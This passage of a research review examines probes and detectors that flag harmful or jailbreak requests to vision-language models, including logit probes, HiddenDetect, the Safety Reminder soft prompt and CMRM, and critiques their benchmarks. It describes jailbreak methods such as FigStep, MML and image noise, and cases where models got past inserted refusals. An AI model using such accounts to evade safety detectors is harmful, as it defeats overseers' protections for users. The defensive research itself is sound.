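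### Three reasons to decline

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of request that a model should not simply answer.

The unanswerable questions came from VizWiz, a collection of questions that blind people asked about photographs they had taken. The photographs sometimes don't show enough to answer the question. VizWiz provided 20,523 training examples and 4,319 test examples.

Other questions were deceptive, such as one about what three cats are doing when the picture shows two. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 write 1,000 of these using the published method for the MAD-Bench benchmark, whose data was not yet public. They used a different prompt to have it write 1,000 normal questions.

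For harmful requests, Zhao and colleagues used MM-SafetyBench's 1,680 harmful questions with the combined pictures. The benchmark has no harmless questions, so they first took some from ordinary benchmarks. The two sets were too easy to tell apart, because they differed in many ways besides harm. They then asked GPT-4 for safe questions on nine subjects, including health, finance and politics, and converted them into pictures and questions in the style of the attacks, which gave them 1,800 safe items.

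The harm classifier was trained on 90 of the safe items, 130 of the harmful ones, and 1,000 ordinary examples, counted as safe, from LLaVA's training data. It was tested on the remaining 1,710 safe and 1,550 harmful items.

Each request came in three forms. The first was the original question. The second added a hint telling the model to decline if following the instruction could cause harm. The third asked the model to answer "Yes" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it was safe. For the other tasks, the hint and the yes-or-no prompt were about unanswerable or deceptive questions instead of harm.

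### The probe against the model's own judgement

Given the original questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B complied with 70.8% of the harmful ones, while the probe missed 7.0% of them and had an AUROC of 0.970. LLaVA was fooled by 80.0% of the deceptive questions, and the probe missed 7.2%.

The probe also raised false alarms. Its 90.1% accuracy on the harm task implies that it flagged about one in eight safe items. LLaVA's own accuracy was only 65.6%, but that figure implies that it declined fewer than one in 50 safe items. A developer could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the probe would then miss more attacks.

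Zhao and colleagues tested seven models: LLaVA-1.5 in two sizes, InstructBLIP, mPLUG-Owl, LLaMA-Adapter, MMGPT and MiniGPT-4. The probe's AUROC on the harm task was between about 0.90 and 0.98 for every model and all three forms of the request.

The models' own judgements varied far more. When Zhao and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-7B whether a request could cause harm, and ranked the requests by its score for the word "No", the AUROC was 0.440, slightly worse than guessing. A probe on all the logits from the same question reached 0.967. So this model didn't know which requests were harmful, if knowing means being able to say so when asked. LLaVA-1.5-13B failed to recognise only 7.1% of the harmful requests, but its accuracy of 58.7% implies that it also classified about 72% of the safe items as harmful.

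The probe also improved on the judgements of LLaVA-NeXT models with 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters, and it reached 0.935 on Cobra, which isn't a transformer. The improvement for the 34-billion-parameter model was 62.8 percentage points of AUROC. Since AUROC can't exceed 1, the model's own score must have been 0.372 or less, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Much of the improvement therefore comes from a poor baseline.

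### Later words and earlier layers

The probe became less accurate when Zhao and colleagues trained it on the logits for the second and later tokens of the answer. They suggest that the model has the most information at the beginning and then "fools itself" as it writes. A simpler explanation is that the logits for a later token mainly reflect how to continue a particular sentence. The model can still attend to the whole prompt, so it may still have the information even if the logits no longer show it.

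The exception was the token that marks the end of the answer, whose logits worked well. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because the model needs to combine information from the question and the answer to decide whether it has finished. These logits don't help prevent harm, since the harmful answer is complete by then.

Zhao and colleagues also trained probes on LLaVA-1.5-7B's hidden states. Probes on the early layers were poor at predicting whether a question was answerable. After about ten of the 32 layers, they did about as well as the logits, and on some middle layers slightly better. Probes on the last few layers did slightly worse at the first word of the answer, but about as well as the logits at the last input position. The logits are therefore a convenient source of the signal, though probably not the best one.

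Having labelled examples seems to matter more than which of the model's values a method reads. On the harm task, again using the direct question about harm, a supervised method that reads parts of the model's attention reached an AUROC of 0.965, almost the same as the logit probe's 0.967. A method from Burns and colleagues that looks for hidden knowledge without labels reached only 0.733. It should have found the distinction between harmful and safe more easily if that were the most prominent distinction in the model. With labels, the probe may be learning whatever separates these two datasets.

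### A classifier that never used LLaVA

To find out where the signal came from, Zhao and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on CLIP, the model that supplies LLaVA's vision encoder. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into vectors called embeddings. They trained and tested the classifier on the same items as before, giving it the image embedding, the text embedding or both. The table gives the AUROC for each task.

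| Input to the classifier | Unanswerable | Harmful | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, image only | 0.800 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
| CLIP, text only | 0.716 | 0.958 | 0.921 |
| CLIP, image and text | 0.862 | 0.953 | 0.912 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, first-token logits | 0.901 | 0.970 | 0.972 |

On the harm task, a classifier using only CLIP's text embedding scored within 0.012 of one using LLaVA's logits. At the thresholds used for the reported figures, it missed 6.4% of harmful requests, compared with 7.0% for the logits. The test was meant to require both the picture and the words, so a classifier that doesn't use the picture should have done poorly.

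The problem is even clearer with the deceptive questions. Nobody can tell whether "What are the three cats doing?" is deceptive without counting the cats in the picture, so a text-only classifier should score about 0.5. CLIP's scored 0.921. It must have detected a difference in how GPT-4 wrote the two sets of questions, which is unsurprising because Zhao and colleagues used a different prompt for each set.

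The harm data contained similar clues. The harmful requests often used phrases such as "without leaving a trace" and "discreetly", which the safe ones did not. The harmful pictures showed illegal activities and harmful text, as intended, but they were also usually darker and gloomier. A classifier could do well by using the phrases or the brightness without representing harm.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that most of the hidden knowledge in LLaVA's logits "actually comes from CLIP". LLaVA uses CLIP's vision encoder but not its text encoder, so this may be partly true of the images but can't be true of the text. The better explanation for the text result is that the two sets are worded differently enough for any competent text encoder to separate them.

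The control doesn't prove that the two classifiers use the same clues. Both would score well on this dataset even if LLaVA's logits reflected real recognition of harm and CLIP's text embedding reflected telltale phrases. The remaining advantage of 0.012 isn't clear evidence either, since LLaVA's language model is probably better than CLIP at processing text. Running LLaVA with a blank image would have been a fairer comparison, because it would have shown how well the backbone does with the words alone.

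The experiment still supports the more modest claim that LLaVA's logits, when it starts to answer, contain information that separates these harmful requests from these safe ones, even though LLaVA complies with most of the harmful ones. That isn't enough to show that LLaVA knows the requests are harmful, because logits preserve many details that have nothing to do with the answer. Fedzechkina and colleagues asked three VLMs for one-word answers to questions such as whether a picture contained a blue sphere. From the logits for that word, linear probes could recover the sphere's size and material, which the question hadn't mentioned. The logits for "Yes" and "No" alone mostly revealed things that changed the answer, such as noise in the picture, but the other logits revealed much more. Logits that preserve a sphere's material could easily preserve traces of an unusual phrase too.

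Zhao and colleagues' additional tasks support the same conclusion. In one, LLaVA named the main object in a photograph, and a classifier then used its logits to choose among 1,000 categories. The classifier was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 57.1% for LLaVA's own answers and 76.2% for CLIP without extra training. The logits therefore contained more information than the answers, but less than CLIP had extracted from the same pictures. Probes on the logits also improved answers about whether an object was in a picture, and they predicted whether a model's solution to a maths problem was correct better than the model did when asked. None of these results shows that the model has made a separate judgement about the question.

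### Other data, other shortcuts

Later experiments with the same safe items support the suspicion that the data is too easy. Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Spot Risks Before Speaking! Unraveling Safety Attention Heads in Large Vision-Language Models*, trained detectors on attention heads, the parallel units in each layer that bring in information from other tokens. Detectors using heads in LLaVA's language model classified 95.4% of the MM-SafetyBench items correctly, and those using heads in its vision encoder, which processes only the picture, classified 94.0%. Zheng and colleagues say that the safe and unsafe items differ only in their images, but CLIP's text result contradicts this. Either the pictures or the words alone seem to be enough to tell the items apart.

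VLGuard is harder to separate by image, since each of its harmless pictures appears with both a safe and an unsafe instruction. The vision encoder was right exactly 50% of the time on VLGuard, while the language model's heads reached 98.4%, so the language model was clearly using the text. It could still have been relying on wording alone, since VLGuard's questions contain the telltale words that Chen and colleagues found. A text-only classifier would have tested this, but the comparison doesn't include one.

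Zheng and colleagues' detector classified 88.6% of VLGuard correctly after training only on MM-SafetyBench, a result that is harder to explain by shortcuts in the images. If it had learned only to detect dark pictures, it could have done no better than guess. It must have learned something about the text, or about how text and image combine, that also applies to VLGuard. Harmful phrasing shared by the two sets may still explain the result. Probes on text-only models have a similar weakness, and *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports false alarms on 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

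In *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained the logit probe on a small mixture of harmful examples from three benchmarks and ordinary questions from three others. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, the probe classified 97.5% of MM-SafetyBench correctly but only 59.2% of VLGuard, even though the training mixture included examples from both. It did better on VLGuard with MiniGPT-v2 (86.8%) and Qwen-VL (82.1%), but with these models it wrongly flagged 30% and 22%, respectively, of the questions in MM-Vet, a test of visual ability that contains nothing harmful.

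Wang and colleagues trained the logit probe for LLaVA-1.5-7B on ten of Zhao and colleagues' harmful and safe items, and it classified 97.0% of the rest correctly. A classifier with 32,000 weights can't learn much about harm in general from ten examples. The result therefore suggests that the harmful and safe items differ in some simple way, although that difference might include real signs of harm.

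Zhao and colleagues recommend building tests that can't be solved from the text or the image alone. For example, a test could include two similar questions about one photograph, only one of which can be answered from the photograph. An image-only classifier would then have to guess, and a text-only one would have little to use. For harmful requests, researchers would also need to pair the same words with harmless and harmful pictures.

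### Probing compared with fine-tuning

If LLaVA's logits contain enough information to identify which requests to decline, training might teach the model to use it. Zhao and colleagues tried this in two ways. They fine-tuned the finished LLaVA-1.5-7B on the combined training data from all six of their tasks, and repeated its visual instruction training with that data added. Both times they used LoRA, which makes fine-tuning take less compute by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged.

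Both methods made LLaVA better at the tasks, but the probes still did better on every task except predicting whether a maths solution was correct. Probes also took less time to train and did not affect the model's other abilities. Zheng and colleagues later found that their attention-head detector did better than the same fine-tuned model on MM-SafetyBench, using a tenth of the training data.

These comparisons show that a probe needs less data than fine-tuning. A probe only has to find one boundary between two groups, whereas fine-tuning has to change how a model writes answers, here for six tasks at once and with few harmful examples. Fine-tuning on better data can match a detector. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B complied with 3.9% of MM-SafetyBench's harmful requests and 0.4% of VLGuard's, while their detector let through 0.6% and 5.3%.

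After the fine-tuning or retraining, new probes on the model's logits usually did worse than before. This is a little surprising if the probes detect a judgement the model makes, since training the model to act on that judgement should make it easier to detect. Perhaps the mixture of tasks made the judgement harder to detect. By contrast, Zheng and colleagues found that a LLaVA model trained on VLGuard refused 81.3% of harmful requests, up from 41.9%, and that more of its attention heads could separate harmful from harmless items. The two studies measured different parts of differently trained models, so they don't settle whether learning to refuse strengthens the signal.

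### Starting the answer with a refusal

Zhao and colleagues also showed how the probe could control the model's answer. The software passes the logits for the model's first token to the probe. If the probe flags the request, the software replaces that token with a prepared opening, which consists of an apology and a statement that an answer would produce harmful content, followed by the word "because". The model then continues from there.

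Sometimes this worked. LLaVA had invented an answer when asked where a piece of mail came from. Given an opening that called the question unanswerable, it guessed at first but then explained that the picture didn't show enough to tell.

The method failed when InstructBLIP received a harmful request about cyber-espionage. The classifier flagged the request, the software inserted the opening, and InstructBLIP generated a statement that sharing the steps would be illegal and unethical, followed by general tips for the activity. In a third example, MiniGPT-4 received an opening that called a question inconsistent with the picture, and continued it with the false explanation that there was no picture.

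The method fails because inserting an opening apology only changes what the model is likely to write next. The original request is still in the prompt and still influences each new word, so a model that would have complied may return to the request after a sentence or two. Training on standard openings can produce the same superficial refusal, except that here the software writes the apology.

Zhao and colleagues presented the method through examples and did not measure how often it prevented harm. The 7.0% figure is the share of harmful requests that the classifier missed, whereas the 70.8% for LLaVA alone is based on the answers it wrote. The 7.0% excludes requests that the classifier caught but the model still answered, as happened with InstructBLIP, and includes missed requests that the model might have refused on its own, so the defence's actual failure rate is unknown.

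Later defences handled flagged requests in different ways. Wang and colleagues' software refuses them outright. Zheng and colleagues' software adds a warning to the prompt and has the model answer again, so that a false alarm doesn't automatically become a refusal. This cut the share of MM-SafetyBench's harmful requests that LLaVA-1.5-7B answered from 87.2% to 3.6%, and the share of safe requests it answered from 94.9% to 90.0%. However, Zheng and colleagues identified refusals by looking for stock phrases, so an answer that apologised and then gave instructions would count as a refusal.

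None of these defences shows whether the model uses the signal that the classifier reads. Inserting an opening changes the output but not the signal. Zheng and colleagues came closer to testing this by switching off 32 of the attention heads that best separated harmful requests. Refusals fell by 15% and MM-Vet scores barely changed, so those heads seem to contribute to refusal. But the result applies only to those heads, and doesn't show that everything a probe can find in the logits affects what the model does.

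### Tests on newer models

All the models in *The First to Know* date from 2023 and early 2024. They had little safety training for images, and several were poor at following instructions, so a probe had plenty of room to improve on them. Some current models refuse most openly harmful requests without a probe.

Wang and colleagues later applied a modified version of the logit probe to a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL. They first transferred information from a middle layer to an earlier one, then trained the probe on the resulting logits. The share of harmful requests that got through fell from 97.2% to zero on MM-SafetyBench and from 82.9% to 8.3% on VLGuard. But they didn't report results for the plain logit probe on this model, so it is unknown how much the transfer step helped.

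*HALP* (2026) tested whether probes on eight VLMs, including Llama-3.2-Vision, Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5-VL, could predict before the model generated its first word that an answer would contain invented details. For most of the models, probes worked best on a late layer at the question's tokens, where information from the image and text had already combined. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, however, features from the image alone were among the most useful, with an AUROC of about 0.79.

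Fedzechkina and colleagues' experiments extend the finding about logits to Qwen3-VL-8B and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, but they concern the contents of pictures, not harmful requests. None of these studies repeats the plain logit probe for harm on a newer model with a text-only control. *HiddenDetect* (2025) instead looks for signs of refusal in the hidden states without training a classifier, which reduces the risk of fitting the peculiarities of a labelled dataset.

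## Finding refusal words in the middle layers

*HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao et al., ACL 2025) lists 20 words associated with refusal and measures how strongly each layer favours them before the model begins its answer. The method did very well in the paper's own tests, but other groups got lower and less consistent results, and on one kind of attack it did worse than guessing.

### From hidden states to words

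Hidden states have the same length in every layer, so a researcher can take one from any layer, multiply it by the matrix that normally turns the last layer's hidden state into logits, and see which words score highest. This technique, often called the logit lens, is only roughly accurate for earlier layers, because training fits the matrix to the last layer.

To choose the words, Jiang and colleagues collected answers to harmful requests with images and picked out the most frequent refusal words. They then looked at the five highest-scoring tokens in each layer, added any that related to refusal, and repeated this until almost nothing new appeared. Only about six of the final 20 entries are words of apology, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", while about a dozen describe harm or warn of it, such as "illegal", "dangerous" and "criminal". The list therefore mixes harmfulness with the decision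 to refuse, which Zhao, Huang and colleagues found at different token positions. This mix may help a detector, since a jailbreak could suppress the apology but leave the associations with crime in place.

The list defines a refusal vector $r$, which has a 1 for each of the 20 tokens and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. The score of layer $l$ is the cosine between this vector and the layer's logits $z_l$ at the last input position:

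$$F_l = \frac{z_l \cdot r}{\lVert z_l \rVert \, \lVert r \rVert}$$

The numerator adds up the logits of the refusal words. The denominator is the overall size of the logits, which keeps layers with larger logits from dominating.

Suppose the vocabulary is "The", "Sure", "sorry" and "illegal", so that $r$ is (0, 0, 1, 1). If one layer's logits are (2, 1, 2, 4), the logits of the refusal words add up to 6 and the logit vector has length 5. The cosine between the logits and $r$ is 6 / (5 × 1.41), or 0.85. For a harmless request with logits (4, 2, 1, 2), it is 0.42.

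The next step selects the layers to use. Jiang and colleagues ran six unsafe and six safe prompts through the model, averaged the scores of each group at every layer, and subtracted the safe average from the unsafe one. The difference at the final layer serves as a baseline. The method keeps the range from the first layer that exceeds this baseline to the last one that does. For a new prompt, it adds up the scores across that range and compares the total with a threshold. (The main version uses the trapezoid rule, which counts the first and last layers of the range at half weight.)

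Here is the whole procedure for a model with four layers:

| Layer | Unsafe examples | Safe examples | Difference | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 4 (final) | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The differences at layers 2 and 3 are larger than the final layer's 0.10, so the method keeps those two layers. Their scores add up to 0.90 for the unsafe examples, 0.35 for the safe ones and 0.70 for the new prompt. A threshold halfway between the two groups, at 0.625, would flag the new prompt. At the final layer, the new prompt scores 0.20, the same as the safe average, so a detector using only that layer would not flag it.

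LLaVA-1.6-7B behaves somewhat like this toy model. The selected range is layers 16 to 29 of 32. FigStep attacks and ordinary questions were furthest apart at layers 22 to 24, and by the final layer many attacks had lower refusal scores than harmless questions. On FigStep's images, the AUROC was 0.830 with the selected layers, 0.640 with all layers and 0.502 with only the layers outside the range.

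Jiang and colleagues call the method training-free, and it doesn't update the model's weights, but it does need harmful examples to build the word list and choose the layers. Several of the unsafe prompts they used to choose the layers follow the formats of MM-SafetyBench and FigStep, which they also used to test the method. Using twelve prompts to set only the start and end of a range of layers can't cause much overfitting, but the test was a little easier than one on an entirely new kind of attack.

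### A weaker signal that peaks later

Jiang and colleagues also used the layer scores to study why jailbreaks work. They compared direct and jailbreak versions of harmful requests, each with and without a generated picture. The direct requests had a strong refusal signal with or without the picture. For jailbreaks, the signal was weaker in the early and middle layers and peaked close to the final ones. It peaked latest for jailbreaks with pictures. Attacks succeeded more often when the signal peaked later.

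"Later" here means in a deeper layer, since all of this happens before the model produces its first word. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model has to combine the picture with the text before it can recognize what is being asked, much as it has to work out the meaning of an indirectly worded request. By then, few layers are left to turn the signal into a refusal.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is a correlation based on a handful of curves, and Jiang and colleagues don't give a coefficient. The refusal signal was both weaker and later in the same prompts, so either property could be the one that matters. The evidence from the last layers is also partly circular, because those layers largely determine the first word and can hardly favour "sorry" strongly if a jailbreak has succeeded. Direct requests kept a strong signal with a picture attached, so processing a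 picture can't be enough by itself to suppress it. A researcher could test the explanation by strengthening the refusal signal in an earlier layer and checking whether the same attacks fail more often.

Jiang and colleagues ran one intervention, though it addressed a different question. They multiplied the weights of LLaVA's selected layers by 1.1 or 1.2 and counted refusals of harmless questions that contained alarming words. Refusals rose from 33 to 47 at 1.1 and to 49 at 1.2. Scaling only half of the selected layers had a smaller effect. These layers therefore influence refusal, but scaling their weights also changes everything else they compute. There was also no control that scaled the same number of other layers, so the result doesn't show that the selected layers influence refusal more than others do.

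### The original results and three retests

On LLaVA-1.6-7B, Jiang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.997 for MM-SafetyBench, 0.976 for FigStep's requests written as plain text, 0.868 for XSTest and 0.846 for FigStep's images, for an average of 0.922. The average was 0.903 on CogVLM and 0.826 on Qwen-VL. The best competing method on LLaVA was GradSafe, with an average of 0.798. GradSafe compares the gradients that a compliant answer would produce.

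The highest of these scores is the least informative because the harmless inputs for both image tests came from MM-Vet, whose questions differ from MM-SafetyBench's requests in subject, wording and picture style as well as in harm. XSTest is a better test because its safe questions sound dangerous. The method did fairly well there even though its word list includes "deadly" and "criminal", so it seems to respond to more than alarming vocabulary. It is unclear how much more, because Jiang and colleagues did not compare the method with a text-only classifier.

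Other researchers have since run the method as a baseline for their own detectors. *JailDAM* (Nian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used the same version of LLaVA and also took its harmless inputs from MM-Vet. The method scored 0.827 on MM-SafetyBench but only 0.577 on FigStep's images, not much better than guessing. With the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, it scored about the same on MM-SafetyBench (0.830) but far higher on FigStep (0.862).

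*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) lists the same two figures for the smaller model, to four digits, so they appear to come from Nian and colleagues rather than a second test. It also reports its own retest of the method on a mix of text-only and image-based inputs, with scores of 0.901 on LLaVA-1.6, 0.799 on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.759 on InternVL3.

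*Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a third retest, which used five kinds of attack, including optimised image noise. The table compares this retest's average AUROCs with those from the mixed test set and the original paper.

| Test | LLaVA | CogVLM | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper, average of four test sets | 0.922 | 0.903 | 0.826 (Qwen-VL) |
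| Mixed test set | 0.901 | not tested | 0.799 (Qwen2.5-VL) |
| Five kinds of attack, average | 0.867 | 0.941 | 0.676 (Qwen2.5-VL) |

The averages hide a bad failure on MML, an attack that spreads a disguised request across the image and the text. The AUROC was 0.453 for LLaVA and 0.337 for Qwen2.5-VL, so the method tended to rank these attacks as safer than ordinary questions. When a request is disguised, words like "illegal" may not appear in the middle layers by the last input position. CogVLM reached 0.913 on the same attack, so the failure isn't inherent in the method.

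With a fixed threshold, the method missed about 20% of attacks on LLaVA in the mixed test and flagged 16.8% of harmless inputs. On Qwen2.5-VL, it flagged 37.3% of harmless inputs. Both false-positive rates are too high for practical use.

### Why the results differ

A different choice of layers may explain why Nian and colleagues got lower results than Jiang and colleagues with the same model and the same harmless data, MM-Vet. Jiang and colleagues got 0.960 on MM-SafetyBench and 0.640 on FigStep's images when they used every layer, and 0.750 and 0.502 when they left out the selected ones. Nian and colleagues' results, 0.827 and 0.577, fall between these on both benchmarks, as they might if Nian and colleagues' range had missed many of the useful layers. This is only a guess, because a different word list, or a change in the formatting tokens at the end of the prompt, where the method takes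 its measurements, could have had a similar effect.

The mixed test on LLaVA used the original layers, 16 to 29, so the choice of layers was certainly not the problem there, and the result was close to the original average. But more than half of that test set consists of text-only questions from XSTest and the plain-text version of FigStep, on which Jiang and colleagues had already tested the method. The test is therefore good evidence that their text results hold up, but weaker evidence about how the method performs on images.

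The choice of harmless data probably does matter elsewhere. When Jiang and colleagues paired FigStep's plain-text requests with harmless text questions, the AUROC was 0.976. It was 0.925 when they paired the requests with MM-Vet's image questions and added up the layers slightly differently. The mixed test also includes VizWiz's photographs, many blurred or badly framed, and a single threshold has to work for both these and text without images.

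The lower scores on Qwen2.5-VL suggest that how well the method works depends on the model, although no one has compared Qwen2.5-VL with the older Qwen-VL on the same data. Some entries in the published word list, such as "crim" and "shouldn", are fragments created by how a particular model splits words into tokens. A model with a different vocabulary, or one that refuses in different words, may need a new list.

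Liang and colleagues point out that scoring by cosine similarity weights every feature equally and ignores how features relate to one another. Their detector instead trains a small classifier at each layer, and it reached 1.000 on the MML attacks that the refusal words missed. The hidden states therefore contained the information that the refusal words missed, unless the classifiers picked up some simpler difference between the attacks and the harmless questions. That is quite possible, since they already separated safe and unsafe training-style inputs with over 90% accuracy at the fourth layer, before a model has done much processing of a request's meaning. A fixed list of 20 words can't exploit such differences as freely, so its successes are more meaningful, but it also has less information to use.

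### When the model objects halfway through its answer

A second kind of delay occurs within the answer. Tang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Reminder*, noticed that a VLM sometimes begins to comply with a harmful request and then warns or refuses. They recorded where in the answer this happened for LLaVA and Qwen2-VL on FigStep and MM-SafetyBench. As they allowed longer answers, the refusals clustered near the end.

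They call this "delayed safety awareness" and offer two reasons. A model that has started a harmful answer tends to continue it, because each new word has to fit the ones before it. The answer also gradually describes the picture in words, and the backbone learned to refuse from text. The second reason fits the evidence that VLMs refuse text more reliably than images. But a warning at the end of an answer may also be mostly a stylistic habit, like the disclaimer at the end of medical advice. The position of the warning doesn't show when the model first represented the harm.

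By contrast, Zhao, Xu and colleagues suggested that LLaVA "fools itself" as it writes, but they based this on the logits for later tokens, which may not show everything the model still represents.

The defence interrupts the answer with a soft prompt, a short series of learned vectors that take the place of word embeddings but don't correspond to any real words. It has four vectors. For each harmful training example, Tang and colleagues gave the model the request $x_q$ and the beginning of a harmful answer $x_r$, inserted the soft prompt $s$, and trained it to make a safe continuation $y$ more likely:

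$$L_m = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x_q \oplus x_r \oplus s)$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means that one sequence follows the other. Training changes only the four vectors and leaves the model's weights $\theta$ fixed. For harmless examples, Tang and colleagues cut a good answer at a random point, inserted the same vectors and trained them to let the answer continue as before. This second loss, $L_b$, keeps the soft prompt from turning every answer into a refusal.

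A third loss trains a detector, a linear probe on the final layer's hidden state at the last of the four vectors. This loss also adjusts the soft prompt so that the hidden states of harmful and harmless conversations move further apart. The total loss is $L_m + \alpha L_b + \beta L_{\text{cls}}$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the second and third losses.

While the model is answering, the software runs the detector after every 16 tokens. If the probability of harm exceeds 0.9, the software adds the soft prompt to the text so far, and the model continues from there. Otherwise the answer continues unchanged. The model can therefore produce about a dozen words of a harmful answer before the first check. HiddenDetect can block a request before the first word.

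The table shows the average attack success rate on three benchmarks (FigStep, MM-SafetyBench and VLSafe) and against optimised image noise. "Prompt tuning" is a soft prompt trained on the same data but placed before the request.

| Model | Attack | No defence | Prompt tuning | Safety Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Benchmarks | 76.1% | 3.9% | 3.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Image noise | 94.2% | 61.8% | 3.6% |
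| Qwen2-VL-7B | Benchmarks | 19.9% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Image noise | 95.4% | 53.0% | 7.9% |

The position of the soft prompt made hardly any difference on the benchmarks but a very large difference against image noise. This makes sense if the noise works mainly by getting the model to start its answer compliantly, because a soft prompt in the middle of the answer acts only after the model has done so. The results don't show how well the defence would work against noise tuned to defeat it, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test optimised text attacks.

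Usefulness fell slightly for LLaVA, whose MM-Vet score went from 31.4 to 31.0, and more for Qwen2-VL, whose score went from 59.0 to 55.8. Refusals of MM-Vet's harmless questions rose from 0.5% to 1.8% for LLaVA and from 1.4% to 4.6% for Qwen2-VL. Generation became about 10% slower.

The detector flags more harmless prompts than the model refuses. On 400 harmful and 400 harmless prompts, LLaVA's detector caught 98.5% of the harmful ones, but its precision of 87.8% implies that it also flagged about 14% of the harmless ones. This is partly because the detector runs 16 times during a 256-token answer, and a single alarm is enough to flag the prompt. If each check had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 15% of harmless answers of that length would trigger at least one. Most false alarms evidently don't lead to refusals, because the soft prompt was also trained to let harmless answers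 continue.

Tang and colleagues say the soft prompt reactivates an awareness the model already has. The prompt's small size supports this. For LLaVA, its four vectors contain only about 16,000 numbers, too few to hold much knowledge about harm, so the model must supply most of the distinction between harmful and harmless text. But that distinction may apply more to the half-written answer than to the original request, because every harmful training example included the start of a harmful answer. The detector isn't independent evidence of earlier awareness, because training shaped the hidden states it reads. When Tang and colleagues stopped the detector's loss from adjusting the soft prompt, the attack success rate on FigStep rose from 1.4% to 9.1%. A probe trained on the unmodified model, at the same points in the same answers, would show more directly whether the model had this awareness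 without the soft prompt.

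## What adding an image does to the internal refusal signal

VLMs often answer harmful requests that their backbones would refuse. The image may stop the model from recognising the harm, which seems to fit requests whose harm appears only in the picture. Alternatively, the model may recognise the harm but still fail to refuse, which fits requests with openly harmful words. The evidence is indirect, because the main experiments read hidden states at the last input position. In text-only models, hidden states there reflect whether the model will refuse more than whether the request is harmful.

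### The effect of a blank image

*Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of the problem comes from what the picture shows. It used VLSafe, a set of 1,110 harmful written requests, each paired with a harmless picture that the model doesn't need in order to answer.

LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 1.9% of these requests without an image. Adding a written caption in place of the picture raised this only to 5.5%, but the rate was 61.5% with the original pictures, 56.9% with a blank image, and 57.2% when noise obscured the pictures. Most of the increase therefore came from attaching an image at all, whatever it showed.

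The gap was smaller for 330 written jailbreaks. LLaVA answered 12.7% of them unsafely without an image, 21.5% with a related photograph and 23.9% with a blank image. This makes sense, since these prompts already get past some of the backbone's refusals without an image.

Liu and colleagues suggest that prompts with images produce hidden states unlike those on which the backbone learned to refuse, because developers train the vision encoder and the backbone separately. When they plotted the final layer's hidden states at the last input position, prompts with images formed a separate group from those without. The plot alone can't show that this difference causes the unsafe answers, so they tried removing the difference.

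### Subtracting the shift

Their method, Cross-Modality Representation Manipulation (CMRM), estimates what the hidden state would be if the image added its content without the side effects of being an image:

$$h^* = h_o + \alpha\,(h_t - h_c)$$

Here $h_o$ is the hidden state for the original prompt, $h_t$ is for the text alone, and $h_c$ is for the text with a meaningless image, such as a blank one. The formula subtracts $h_c - h_t$, the shift that a meaningless image causes. The constant $\alpha$ controls how much of the shift to remove, and $\alpha = 1$ removes all of it.

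For example, suppose the hidden state is (2, 6) for a question alone, (5, 5) with a blank image and (6, 7) with a photograph. The blank image causes a shift of (3, −1). Subtracting this from (6, 7) gives (3, 8). The corrected state still differs from the text-only state by (1, 2), which should represent what the photograph shows.

One version of CMRM calculates the shift separately for every prompt. The other calculates it for a collection of prompts in advance and uses the direction along which the differences vary most. Both correct the hidden state at the last input position in every layer.

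The separate calculation reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe answers on VLSafe from 61.53% to 3.15%, and the shared one reduced them to 5.41%. Correcting only layers 5 to 24 left 16.9% of answers unsafe. A shared shift calculated only from VLSafe also reduced unsafe answers on the written jailbreaks, from 21.5% to 6.1%.

In Liu and colleagues' own tests, the separate calculation reduced usefulness only slightly. LLaVA's accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, fell from 68.0% to 66.1%, and its score for answering questions about everyday photographs fell from 79.2 to 77.3.

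A retest found a much larger drop in benchmark performance. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, applied the same version of CMRM to the same LLaVA model. The model's ScienceQA accuracy fell from 64.0% to 45.2%, and its MM-Vet score fell from 32.1 to 15.3. The defence also worked less well on their harmful requests. Both groups used ScienceQA, so the choice of benchmark can't explain why their results on it differ. The groups may have used different values of $\alpha$ or corrected different layers, and Liu and colleagues had warned that removing too much of the shift makes answers less useful.

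CMRM's success on VLSafe suggests that the shift affects refusal, but doesn't show whether it stops the model from recognising harm or only from refusing, because reversing either effect would make the answers safer. Other researchers correct for a similar shift by re-centring hidden states with neutral images.

### Harmful pictures that look safe to a probe

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, argue that the image distorts the model's recognition of harm. They studied prompts in which the picture supplies part of the meaning. For example, a user might ask how to make "this product" and attach a picture of a bomb. They made a text-only version of each prompt by replacing the picture with a caption.

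Linear probes were trained on LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B to separate safe prompts from unsafe ones. In the middle layers, probes trained and tested on text-only versions of the prompts were right about 90% of the time. Those trained and tested on the prompts with images were right only about 65% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

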